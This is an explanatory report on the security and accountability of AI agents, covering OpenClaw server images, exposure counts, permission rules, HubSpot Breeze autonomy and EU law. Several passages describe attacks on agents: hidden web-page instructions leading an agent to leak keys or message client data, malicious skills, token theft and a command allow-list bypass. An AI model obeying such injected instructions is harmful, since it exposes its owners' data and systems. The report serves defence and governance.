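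IBM's own test showed that professional developers with a formal review process missed weaknesses in the shared host, so it makes little sense to expect a customer-service manager to guard against them. Most agents also need much the same isolation, so specialists can build it once for others to reuse.

If a ready-made sandbox fails, it fails for everyone who relies on it. Cohen calls n8n's sandbox "genuinely well-designed", yet it failed twice in four days. Cohen recommends isolating the running program, so that any code getting past inspection can reach very little. Protection also has to be on by default. KIberblick reports that Langflow 1.12.8 shipped with a setting enabled that logs in every visitor as an administrator without a password.

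Prebuilt protection helps much less with rules that depend on the agent's job. A perfect sandbox would not have prevented the free trip in Tenable's experiment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that an enforced policy can still be the wrong one, and that administrators can make it too permissive. According to the paper, setting the right policy is especially hard for agents that take on whatever task a user types, because their permissions have to change with each task.

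Many low-code agents have a narrower job, which makes the problem easier. Before publishing a refund agent, a platform could ask the agent's maker for the largest refund it may pay, the oldest order it may refund and the addresses it may email, and enforce those limits outside the model. The maker would need to know the shop's refund policy, but wouldn't need to understand containers or prompt injection.

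## OpenClaw on rented servers: what a ready-made image decides for its user

A ready-made server image determines most of an agent's security settings before the customer first logs in. The cloud host that offers the image can't patch every customer's agent centrally, as a platform provider can. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that DigitalOcean and other hosts offer this way, is the best-known example because so many people installed it so quickly.

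The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. In the last week of January 2026, he renamed it Moltbot, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and then OpenClaw. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gained 60,000 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub within four days of the second renaming and had more than 360,000 by late April.

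*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the program into five parts. A gateway receives messages from the chat services and controls who may connect. A runtime prepares the text for the model and acts on the model's replies. Tools let the model read files, browse the web or send messages. Users can also add skills, which are packages of extra abilities that strangers may have written. Stored sessions let the agent continue a task days later. On a rented server, the gateway needs the most protection because anyone who controls it also controls the agent.

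### From the button to a running agent

Suppose a freelance bookkeeper wants an assistant she can message from her phone, and chooses the OpenClaw image that DigitalOcean described in July 2026.

| What she does | What the image has already settled |
|---|---|
| Presses the deploy button | The operating system, the supporting software and OpenClaw version 2026.5.6 |
| Waits for the server to start | A random access token for the gateway, firewall rules, and an account without administrator rights for the agent |
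| Logs in, chooses a model provider and pastes in her key | The file that stores the key, which the agent's account can't edit |
| Opens the dashboard and pairs her browser with it | The dashboard's address, which is the server's public one |
| Connects Telegram and approves her own user ID | A rule that strangers can't talk to the agent until she approves them |
| Gives the agent its first task | A sandbox that blocks web access, commands and most file changes |
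| Uses the agent for months | No new version until she runs an update script as administrator |

Most of these are good choices. A stranger who finds the dashboard needs the token and an approved browser to get in. If the model follows a hostile instruction, it does so from an account that can't change system files.

The network settings are easy to misread because the firewall limits how often outsiders can connect to OpenClaw's ports but doesn't block them. A web server on the machine also forwards visitors to the gateway. Anyone on the internet can therefore reach the bookkeeper's login page, and her safety depends on the token and the pairing.

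OpenClaw's version numbers start with the year and month, so the version in the image was at least seven weeks old when DigitalOcean generated its page on 24 July. Until its owner ran the update script, a new server would have had any flaw that the developers had fixed since that version's release.

Users may stop using the sandbox on the first day. According to DigitalOcean's FAQ, the most common complaint after a fresh install is that the agent can only chat. The remedy is to change three settings, which sends commands through the gateway, turns off approval prompts, and gives commands the widest permissions. DigitalOcean explains that nobody is at a rented server to approve commands, so any that wait for approval hang forever. Six answers in the FAQ lead to one or more of these changes.

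DigitalOcean gives a doubtful reason for considering the changes safe, which is that they loosen restrictions inside the sandbox without removing it. The protections it lists, such as no access to system files and no administrator rights, come from the agent's restricted account, not from a container. DigitalOcean also describes OpenClaw in one part of its page as running directly on the operating system and in another as running inside containers. If the first description is right, commands sent through the gateway could run outside any container. The restricted account would still protect the server, but not the client records the bookkeeper gives her agent to work on.

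### China's alert and guidelines

In March 2026 China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned about OpenClaw's rapid spread. China Daily reports that the team noted that downloads were surging and that all the major Chinese clouds offered one-click deployment. It called the default security settings "extremely fragile". OpenClaw can access files and outside services and install extensions, so an attacker who gets in can easily take over the whole system. CNCERT also cited several published flaws and the risk that hidden instructions in web pages could make an agent reveal its keys. It advised users to tighten network controls, check where plugins come from and install patches promptly.

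CNCERT's warning is about OpenClaw in general. It mentions one-click services in describing the software's spread but doesn't compare servers launched from an image with those set up by hand.

A centre under the Ministry of Public Security issued its own warning on 13 March. The centre found that default settings left many systems open to any outside address, that remote access required no authentication, and that keys and chat records might be in plain text (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*).

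On 22 March CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published OpenClaw guidelines for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers. Under the guidelines, individual users should install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device, virtual machine or isolated container, avoid running it with administrator rights, and keep sensitive personal data out of it. Cloud providers should carry out security assessments, strengthen the basic protection of their servers, build in safeguards, and protect data and the software supply chain. Cui doesn't detail the duties of companies and developers.

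When someone uses a ready-made image, the cloud provider does much of what the guidelines ask of the user. The provider decides which account the bookkeeper's agent runs under and whether it runs in a container. Only the bookkeeper can keep sensitive data away from the agent, and that is hard when it reads her email.

CyberDesserts (2026) reports in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* that on 11 March Chinese authorities barred state enterprises and agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices, while local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on it.

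### Local or open to the network

The Ministry's centre described OpenClaw as open to connections from any address by default, while *OpenClaw in the Wild*, from the internet-scanning company Censys, described the default as local, meaning that OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The default depends on the version and on whether OpenClaw runs in a container.

The best evidence for February is *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, in which OpenClaw users checked the program's code. For later versions, the best evidence is the project's own documentation, including *Network exposure*.

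| Version or date | Ordinary install | Container | Connections from other computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026.2.6-3, February 2026 | Local only | The supplied Docker Compose setup opens the gateway to the network | Need a token or password |
| Documentation, September 2026 | Local only | Local inside the container, so the user has to open it | Need authentication |
| Documentation, October 2026 onwards | Local only | Open to the network if OpenClaw detects a container | Need authentication |

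The centre's claim about addresses was therefore right for one common container setup but wrong for an ordinary install. Its claim about authentication was out of date for new installs by March, because the February version would not start with an open address without a token or password. Alibaba Cloud's *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now* confirms that early versions did not enforce tokens, and many people were still running those versions.

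OpenClaw's *Security* now describes the settings as "conservative defaults" and names container images as a deliberate exception.

In early versions of OpenClaw, even a local-only gateway could be open to everyone. The gateway accepted connections from its own computer without a password. Many people put it behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them on. If they configured the proxy badly, every request seemed to come from the gateway's own computer, so anyone could connect without a password. OpenClaw now rejects connections through a proxy that the owner hasn't listed as trusted.

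A container's ports may also stay open after the customer has blocked them in the server's firewall. According to OpenClaw's documentation, Docker routes traffic to a container's published ports through its own rules, so the server's usual firewall rules may not apply. The documentation recommends scanning the server from outside to check.

On a rented server, the host's choices matter more than the project's default. DigitalOcean's image puts the dashboard on a public address even if the gateway behind it accepts only local connections.

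### How many installs were exposed

Censys and the security firm Hunt.io, in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), published early counts of exposed OpenClaw instances. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) report two counts from SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security. Claw Times summarises an interview in which Etay Maor of Cato Networks searched Censys's data live. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a public watchboard. The latest figure comes from ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), a machine-written summary of an Axios article.

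| Date in 2026 | Count | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys searched for the dashboard's page title |
| 3 February | Over 17,500 | Hunt.io searched for installs with one particular flaw |
| 9 February | 40,214, at 28,663 addresses | SecurityScorecard matched the dashboard's icon, certificates and domain names |
| 12 February | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's updated count |
| March | About 500,000 | Maor's live search of Censys data |
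| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts searched Censys data for recent responses on four ports |
| April | 250,586 | Entries on the watchboard |
| October | Over 54,000 | Censys data on exposed control panels |

The two March counts differ about eightfold, although both used the same company's data. CyberDesserts counted only servers that had answered a scan since 30 March on one of four ports. This excludes dead servers, but it also misses live ones on other ports, probably including the bookkeeper's, whose dashboard is at an ordinary web address. Claw Times doesn't give Maor's search terms, so it is hard to tell what his figure includes. A broad search can count one install several times, for example under its IP address and again under its domain name.

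The January count, by contrast, would have missed installs with the title OpenClaw. Censys searched for pages with Clawdbot or Moltbot in the title, two days after Steinberger had adopted the new name.

CyberDesserts compares its count of 63,070 exposed installs with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by 53% in six weeks. Some owners surely did close their ports, but the two companies used different methods, and Maor's figure suggests that exposure rose. The counts support only the conclusion that at least tens of thousands of installs were reachable throughout the year.

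An install is reachable if it answers requests from the internet, vulnerable if it has a flaw that an attacker could use, and compromised if someone has broken in. Most of the dashboards that Censys found in January required a token, so finding one was not enough to get in.

In early February, SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 reachable OpenClaw installs, of which 12,812 (32%) appeared to have flaws that would let an attacker run code on the server. The company linked 549 (1.4%) to earlier breach activity, but this doesn't prove that anyone had broken in through OpenClaw. Estimates of the vulnerable share conflict. Infosecurity Magazine gives 63%, and SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%, perhaps because the company was updating its data every 15 minutes.

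Some news reports confused exposed systems with compromised ones. SecurityScorecard counted 28,663 addresses with a reachable control panel, but Çelebi (2026) wrote that hackers were compromising more than 28,000 systems.

An install can be vulnerable even if it isn't reachable from the internet. To exploit the flaw that Hunt.io searched for, an attacker had to get the owner to open a malicious link. The web page then stole the owner's token and used it to run commands. This also worked against a gateway that listened only locally, which none of these scans would have found. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw.

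### The case for a hardened image

DigitalOcean's *7 OpenClaw Security Challenges to Watch for in 2026* argues that the company's image is safer than an install on a personal laptop. The agent runs on a separate machine, away from the owner's files, browser logins and work passwords. An intruder who takes over the bookkeeper's server would get whatever she had connected to the agent, but nothing else on her laptop. She also rents a whole virtual server, so other customers' agents don't run beside hers in weakly isolated containers, as they could on the platform IBM tested.

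The image also handles setup that many users don't know how to do. To do the same by hand, the bookkeeper would have to create a token and a restricted account, write firewall rules and set up containers. She might copy these steps from a tutorial and miss one without noticing, since the agent would work just as well without it.

ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises an October experiment in which Parvez Mohammed ran an ordinary install of OpenClaw 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini. The agent could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder, and OpenClaw's built-in security audit gave a critical warning because sandboxing was off while web access was on. The experiment covered only one machine with a small model. DigitalOcean's image would at least have started with the sandbox on.

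Steinberger thinks OpenClaw's reputation is worse than it deserves. On OpenClaw's blog, he counts 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, of which the project published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 that claimed a critical flaw, it closed 95. The project was judging reports about itself, but some of his examples are plainly not flaws, such as the complaint that someone who already has the token can do harm.

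Steinberger also objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He says the researchers disabled the guardrails and sandboxing, then presented the failures as what ordinary users get. According to him, OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent, and a company should give each group of people who trust one another its own agent and credentials. A small server for one customer fits that design well.

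The documented protections differ between hosts:

| Setting | DigitalOcean | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | On, with limits on how often anyone can connect | One-click shutdown on its simple application servers, from version 2026.2.9 |
| Port | Ordinary web address, through a web server | Random port from version 2026.2.9 |
| Who may message the agent | Only people the owner approves, by default | The customer is advised to set a list of permitted users |
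| Tools | Blocked by the sandbox until the owner changes three settings | Messaging tools only, for new installs from version 2026.3.2 |
| Updates | A script that the owner runs | The owner upgrades, to at least version 2026.2.9 |

Alibaba Cloud's shutdown switch is the stronger network protection, because a stranger can't attack a page that doesn't respond. The random port helps less, because it hides the gateway from scanners that try only OpenClaw's usual port, 18789, but not from those that try every port. Alibaba Cloud attributes the random port to OpenClaw, but OpenClaw's documentation still lists 18789 as the default, so the change may be specific to Alibaba's servers.

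DigitalOcean configures more in advance than Alibaba Cloud, which leaves more for customers to set up themselves from its security page. Neither can do much about malicious skills. The security firm Koi audited 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's public marketplace and found 341 malicious ones. DigitalOcean acknowledges that such a skill runs the same way on a cloud server as on a laptop.

Nobody appears to have measured whether installs from images are safer than manual ones. SecurityScorecard found that 45% of exposed installs were on Alibaba Cloud and 24.5% on DigitalOcean, according to the February code check. Both companies also rent plain servers on which people install OpenClaw by hand, so the figures don't show how many of the exposed installs came from an image.

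Even a count of exposed installs made from images would need a comparison with all installs. Suppose 80,000 of 100,000 installs came from images, as did 6,000 of the 10,000 exposed ones. Most exposed installs would then have come from images, yet only 7.5% of image installs would be exposed, compared with 20% of manual installs. A fair test would also have to look at missing authentication and old versions, since DigitalOcean's image is reachable by design.

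### When permission rules overlap

More security settings don't always make an agent safer. OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* lists rules for how people log in, what role each person has, which devices the owner has approved, which tools are allowed or denied, and when a sandbox is compulsory. Each rule meets a real need, but an agent's actual permissions depend on how the rules combine. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, and a tester who starts from the defaults and changes one setting at a time checks only 11 of them.

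Suppose the bookkeeper wants a small program to read her agent's past conversations but not to give the agent orders. She gives the program the gateway's shared token and has it request read-only rights. According to OpenClaw, a request for narrower rights has no effect when made with a shared token, so the program gets full control. The token and the rule about rights both work as documented, but she was mistaken about which takes priority.

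A rule may also cover less than the user assumes. Pairing controls who can message the agent but doesn't limit where the agent can send messages. According to OpenClaw, an agent with the messaging tool can by default send to other conversations and chat services. If hidden instructions on a web page fooled the bookkeeper's agent, the agent might send a client's figures to someone she had never approved.

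Developers make similar mistakes in code. In IBM's test of a coding assistant, Eykholt and colleagues found that the assistant did not check a command against its forbidden list if the command matched its permitted list, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one.

The security firm Trail of Bits found related problems in OpenClaw itself. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws from the firm's audit: 2 of high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. Some permissions did not carry through when one request led to several steps, and some checks were inconsistent because the same thing had more than one internal name. In other cases, the program checked one resource and then acted on another, or kept a long task running after its owner had lost access.

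OpenClaw's audit command helps because it checks the settings in force. This command warned Mohammed about web access without a sandbox. The bookkeeper would have to know it exists and run it again after following the advice in DigitalOcean's FAQ.

### Patches that wait for the customer

OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaws from the audit in version 2026.8.1 and in the long-term support version 2026.7.33. The version on DigitalOcean's July page is older than both. At the end of August, the developers released OpenClaw 2.0, which is easier to install. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, the new version adds a sandbox for untrusted code but leaves it off by default, and stores secrets in a protected place without encrypting them.

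When a cloud host updates its image, only servers launched afterwards get the new version. If DigitalOcean updates the image on Monday, a bookkeeper who launched her server on Sunday keeps the old version until she logs in as administrator and runs the update script. Claw Times reports that OpenClaw has no central way to patch installs or switch them off.

In February, many owners had not yet updated. In SecurityScorecard's data, 78% of the exposed dashboards still had the name Clawdbot or Moltbot. Steinberger had dropped those names less than two weeks earlier, but the old dashboards predated important security fixes from late January.

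There is no comparable figure for late 2026. The October count of 54,000 exposed control panels doesn't show how many were out of date. In the same data, though, roughly 77,000 of nearly 114,000 exposed n8n servers ran critically vulnerable versions, so it would be surprising if most OpenClaw owners had kept their software up to date.

Closing a port removes a server from these counts but doesn't update its software. CyberDesserts found database software on thousands of the machines that were running OpenClaw in March, and an agent on such a machine keeps all its access after the port is closed. It can still read a hostile email or web page, because it fetches those itself.

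Cloud hosts could shorten the delay by having their images install security fixes automatically. An automatic update can break a working agent, and Steinberger admits that some of OpenClaw's security fixes removed features for ordinary users. Hosts could reduce that risk by using the long-term support version and applying only its security fixes, and they could let customers choose to update by hand.

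## HubSpot Breeze and the AI Agent Index: who answers for an agent made by two parties

The bookkeeper who launches OpenClaw on a rented server is responsible for almost everything her agent does there. Responsibility is harder to assign on a business platform, where the provider supplies the model, the tools and often most of the instructions, and the customer supplies the rest. HubSpot's customers build Breeze agents this way. HubSpot sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which keeps a company's contacts, sales and support requests in one database. Breeze agents read and change those records.

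Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 agent products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and used Breeze as a case study. They argue that when two parties make an agent, neither fully controls or sees the other's part.

### From a template to a running agent

A HubSpot customer can install a ready-made agent from HubSpot's marketplace, such as one that researches other companies, and adapt a clone of it. According to HubSpot's *Use assistants and agents in Breeze studio*, a help page from April 2026, the customer can't edit the clone's default instructions or remove its default tools. The customer can add instructions about tone, structure or format, attach company documents, add tools and choose a trigger. Outside developers supply some of the tools, so an agent may have three or four makers.

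HubSpot has since added a builder in which makers write all the instructions themselves. HubSpot's *Create and customize agents in the agent builder* (October 2026) suggests describing the agent's role, goal, approach and output. Makers can test the agent before publishing without using the credits that HubSpot charges for live runs.

HubSpot's *Meet Agent Hub and Agent Builder* describes an agent that the tutoring firm Ignite Reading built to look up school districts' calendars. Each lookup used to take a person 15 to 20 minutes and now takes seconds, which saves the firm more than 350 hours a year. That is roughly 1,050 to 1,400 lookups a year, which is believable for a firm working in over 25 states. A wrong term date is also fairly easy to correct.

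Agents that change records or publish content need closer supervision. HubSpot's *Use tools in Breeze studio* explains that tools that do these things require permission before they act, unless the maker turns off the "Review before running this tool" switch. Custom agents can't change CRM records until someone turns on write access, according to HubSpot's *Run agents and review output*.

Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze agents with automatic triggers could work in the background without approval. According to HubSpot's later help pages, if the review switch is on, a workflow also needs approval before it updates a CRM record, and waiting runs appear in an inbox as "Needs approval". The check therefore still applies when a trigger starts the agent, but nobody is there to respond right away. A salesperson who starts an agent by hand can approve its update a few seconds later. If a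 web form starts the agent at two in the morning, the update waits until somebody opens the inbox. A maker with fifty updates waiting every morning will be tempted to turn the switch off, and then nobody sees a change before it happens. Automated runs also use the permissions of the agent's owner, so they carry the risks of maker credentials.

### Five levels of autonomy

Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy on a five-level scale that Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed in 2025. The scale classifies an agent by the role its user plays.

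| Level | User's role | A refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator: directs the work and makes the decisions | Drafts a reply when an employee asks for one |
| L2 | Collaborator: plans and shares the work with the agent | Checks the order while the employee writes the reply |
| L3 | Consultant: gives advice while the agent takes the initiative | Handles the case and asks about unclear points |
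| L4 | Approver: steps in only when the agent needs it | Prepares the refund and waits for a yes |
| L5 | Observer: can watch but not take part | Sends the refund |

People designing agents on business platforms set up triggers, actions and restrictions by hand, and 8 of the 13 platforms offered AI help at L1 or L2. Once deployed, the agents often ran at L3 to L5. Staufer and colleagues name six products, including Copilot Studio and n8n, whose agents could respond to an event without human involvement in the task. They put Breeze at L1 to L3 during design and at L5 when an automatic trigger starts it.

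By the scale's definitions, a triggered Breeze agent with the review switch on is closer to L4. Turning that switch off can therefore move the agent up a level while its model, instructions and tools stay the same. Staufer and colleagues point out that more autonomy isn't necessarily better. It also isn't always worse, since nobody needs to approve a calendar lookup. But a maker who has worked closely on the design may feel that she has supervised the agent, when she has supervised only its settings and a few trial runs.

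### What the Index found on 13 business platforms

The Index began with 95 candidates. To be included, a product had to act with some independence, be publicly available, work with little configuration, and either come from a significant developer or attract wide interest. The 30 that qualified were 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. Seven of the paper's authors filled in 45 fields for each product, and a second person checked every entry.

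The AI Agent Index relies only on public information as of 31 December 2025, such as documentation, websites and demonstrations, and includes no experiments on the agents. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter replied, and four companies sent substantive comments.

Eight of the 13 enterprise platforms had a visual canvas on which makers arrange an agent's steps. Seven described guardrails that a customer could set up but no sandboxing or other containment. The enterprise platforms also had the largest share of empty safety fields:

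| Type of product | Products | Safety fields | Fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 104 | 69 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Chat products | 12 | 96 | 42 (44%) |
| All | 30 | 240 | 135 (56%) |

Across the Index, 227 fields were empty. If the researchers counted blanks the same way throughout, only 92 of the 1,110 fields outside the safety category (8%) were empty. Companies evidently publish far more about what their agents can do than about how they tested them. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* lists four products with published safety evaluations of the agent itself, none an enterprise platform.

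A safeguard may exist even where its field is empty. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed an absence. A platform may isolate its customers' agents well and keep the details private, partly to avoid helping attackers. One of the eight safety fields records known incidents, so a blank there could mean that none occurred. Eight products had a known incident or reported concern. Even if the other 22 counted as blanks, leaving that field out would lower the overall share of blanks only from 56% to 54%.

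A filled field in the index doesn't show that a safeguard works. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot used a protective layer called PurpleLlama and had hired the firm PacketLabs for a penetration test, but they found no published methods or results.

Some entries in the index are already out of date. Staufer and colleagues thought Breeze had a "natural sandbox" because its agents worked mainly on a company's internal records. By August 2026, according to HubSpot's *Create workflows in Agent Hub*, a Slack message could start a workflow that could run custom code and change a Google Sheet. The October builder also connects agents to outside systems through MCP. A mistake or a hostile message can now affect more systems than it could when the researchers looked.

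### Stop controls

Twenty of the 30 products documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four had no documented stop control even though they could run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw an agent from use.

HubSpot's August 2026 instructions do describe a "Turn off" button for workflows, so the AI Agent Index entry no longer describes the product. HubSpot may have added the button after the survey, or may not have documented it where the researchers looked. The instructions don't explain whether the button also stops a run that has already started.

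Suppose a customer-service manager notices that an agent is halfway through paying a list of fifty refunds. Blocking new runs won't stop the remaining payments, so she also needs to halt the current run. If she can't, she can still cancel the agent's access at the payment service, which works even when the platform's own controls fail. She should try all of this on a test agent first, so that she knows what each control does before an emergency.

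HubSpot also limits how often agents can run. The April help page gives a maximum of 1,000 automated runs a day, and HubSpot's *Run agents using workflows* gives 500 a day for the workflow step that calls an agent. These limits would cap the damage from a faulty agent, but the damage could still be high. An agent that wrongly refunded £40 on each of 500 runs would cost the shop £20,000 in a day. The shop would do better to set its own limit on total refunds at the payment service.

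### A wrong refund

Staufer and colleagues call such an agent "a joint product of the platform and the business user". The platform provider can't anticipate every way customers will use it, and the customers can't inspect the model. Breeze also involves OpenAI, because it runs on the company's models and chooses among them automatically. A safety test of the model alone could give false assurance, since the agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, instructions and level of autonomy. As a result, according to the Index, "no single entity bears clear responsibility".

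To test this claim, suppose the online shop moves its refund agent to a platform like Breeze. On 20 November a customer asks for her money back on a £45 lamp that arrived on 11 October, 40 days earlier. The shop's 30-day limit rules out a refund.

The order tool, which the platform provider supplies, gives the delivery date as 11/10/2026, meaning 11 October. The model reads this as an American date, 10 November, and calculates that the parcel arrived 10 days ago. It prepares a refund with the note "delivered 10 November, within policy". An employee with thirty requests in her queue approves the refund, and the shop loses £45.

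| Party | What it controlled | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model tends to read an unclear date | The text sent to the model, if it keeps that text, but not the parcel's real delivery date |
| Platform provider | The tool's date format, the choice of model and the approval screen | The run and the agent's settings, but not whether the refund was correct |
| Maker | The instructions, the choice of tools and the tests | Her settings and test results, but not how the model would read other dates |
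| Deployer (the shop) | Whether to automate refunds, the spending limit, and how much time the approver has | Orders, payments and complaints, but not the model or the platform's code |
| Approving employee | Whether this refund went ahead | The agent's note, and the order itself if she opened it |

Each party could have prevented the mistake, yet none did anything obviously unreasonable. British shops write the day first, and the model read the month first, which would have been right for an American shop. The maker may well have tested the 30-day rule. If her test parcel arrived on 25 October, the agent would have read the date correctly, because 25 can't be a month. The two readings differ on 132 days of the year, so a test using a random date would have a 64% chance of missing the fault.

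To find the cause, an investigator would start with the exact value the order tool returned. If it was 11/10/2026, the tool's ambiguous format contributed to the error. If it was "11 October", the model misread a clear date. If it was 10 November, the fault lies in the tool or the shop's order records. An execution trace should contain this value and, ideally, the model version.

The investigator would also need the agent's settings from that day, in case someone had recently deleted an instruction about date formats. The last record needed is a copy of the approval screen the employee saw. It would show whether she missed "11 October" or was shown only the agent's note, in which case she had little chance of catching the error without opening the order.

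HubSpot keeps some of these records. Its page for each run shows who or what started the run, the sources the agent used and the steps in its reasoning, and customers can filter a workflow's history by version. The help page doesn't mention the raw values that tools return or the model version. The reasoning steps are a useful clue, but the model wrote them, and they may not accurately describe how it reached its answer. Access to records of who edited an agent may depend on what the customer pays. According to *Manage the customer agent*, HubSpot offers an edit history for its ready-made support agent only to Enterprise subscribers.

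A manager who has just lost money to a faulty agent should turn off its workflow and export the run rather than delete the agent. HubSpot's *Understand Agent Hub* warns that deleting an agent permanently deletes all the data associated with it, which would probably include much of the evidence.

The example supports the Index's point about visibility, since no party holds all the records. It gives less support to the claim that nobody is clearly responsible. The provider could fix the date format once for every customer, and the shop could enforce the 30-day rule in code at the payment step. They could make these changes without first agreeing on who was to blame for the £45.

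### What the law settles

If a shop's agent refused a refund that a customer was entitled to, she would complain to the shop, and the shop would have trouble blaming its software. A Canadian tribunal considered a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after buying his ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow this once he had travelled. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

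The decision came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and it doesn't bind other courts. It concerned only the airline and its passenger, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from a supplier. A shop would have the same question about its platform provider.

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep any logs the deployer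 controls for at least six months.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

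Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* give the later dates. Mills (2026) confirms in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU did not postpone the disclosure rule. A lamp shop's refund agent is very unlikely to count as high-risk, so the disclosure rule is the part of the Act that matters most for it.

The Act requires the provider to design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of the 30 products, and enterprise platforms generally left disclosure to their business customers. A contract can make the shop responsible for adding the notice, but it can't cancel the provider's legal duty. It is also unclear who the provider is when a shop has built an agent from a platform's parts and put its own name on it.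 The European Commission published draft guidelines on disclosure and on high-risk classification around the time of the amendment, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary but fits the refund case more closely. It recommends that organisations limit in advance what an agent can reach and do, allocate responsibility among their own staff and with outside suppliers, and require human approval at important points. It also warns that people may come to trust an agent too readily. To follow it, the shop would have to consider whether an employee with thirty requests waiting can really check them. A regulator couldn't fine the shop for ignoring the framework, but the shop's customers or insurers might ask about it.

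### When an edit changes a company's legal role

Editing a template can turn a deployer into a provider under the AI Act, but most edits won't. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists three ways a company can take on a provider's duties for a high-risk system: selling or using it under its own brand, modifying it substantially, or repurposing another company's system for a high-risk use.

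Asking a Breeze agent to write in a friendlier tone does none of these. But if a maker adapts an agent that researches sales prospects so that it ranks job applicants, her employer could become the provider of the new system, because recruitment is on the high-risk list. The employer would then have all of a provider's duties from December 2027, including technical documentation for an agent whose model and tools came from other companies.

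The original provider normally has to cooperate and share the necessary information, but it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in a platform's terms of use could leave the employer with duties it can't fulfil. The maker may not realise this has happened, since she only typed a new goal into a box. HubSpot's locked instructions make such a change harder in its ready-made agents, but a custom agent can have any role and goal its maker writes.

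A company that builds a custom agent from scratch may be its provider from the start, because the Act's definition covers anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name, including for their own use. It is less clear whether filling in a form counts as developing a system, so a company planning a high-risk use should get legal advice before it publishes the agent.

### The platforms' side

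Platform providers have good reasons for leaving many decisions to their customers. HubSpot can't know that a particular shop allows 30 days for returns, or that its owner would refund a regular customer on day 31. If HubSpot had to answer for every refund, it would probably restrict its agents too much for them to be useful to the shop.

HubSpot also gives customers a better view of their agents than they might get by buying each one separately. At the launch of Agent Hub, it described a sales agent contacting a customer the same week a service agent was handling that customer's complaint. A company can now see the status and performance of all its active HubSpot agents in one place. This would help the shop find out which agents were running, though it wouldn't explain the misread date.

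Contracts already allocate many duties between platforms and customers, and can specify who pays for a mistake, who reports a data breach and how long the platform keeps records. To rely on the contract, though, the customer has to show what went wrong, and the platform may hold most of the evidence. A large customer can negotiate for access to traces and advance notice of model changes, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard terms.

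Certifications cover a different part of the problem. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot listed several compliance standards, including SOC 2, under which an outside auditor examines a company's controls over security and customer data. HubSpot's trust page, *Breeze Agents*, also maps its security controls to frameworks from NIST and from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. This information is useful to a shop that can't audit HubSpot itself.

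But an auditor usually examines the platform without the instructions, tools and documents that a particular customer adds. The audit doesn't test how the refund agent handles an order dated 11/10/2026. A certificate also doesn't show how often an agent follows a company's policy, or how often employees catch its mistakes.

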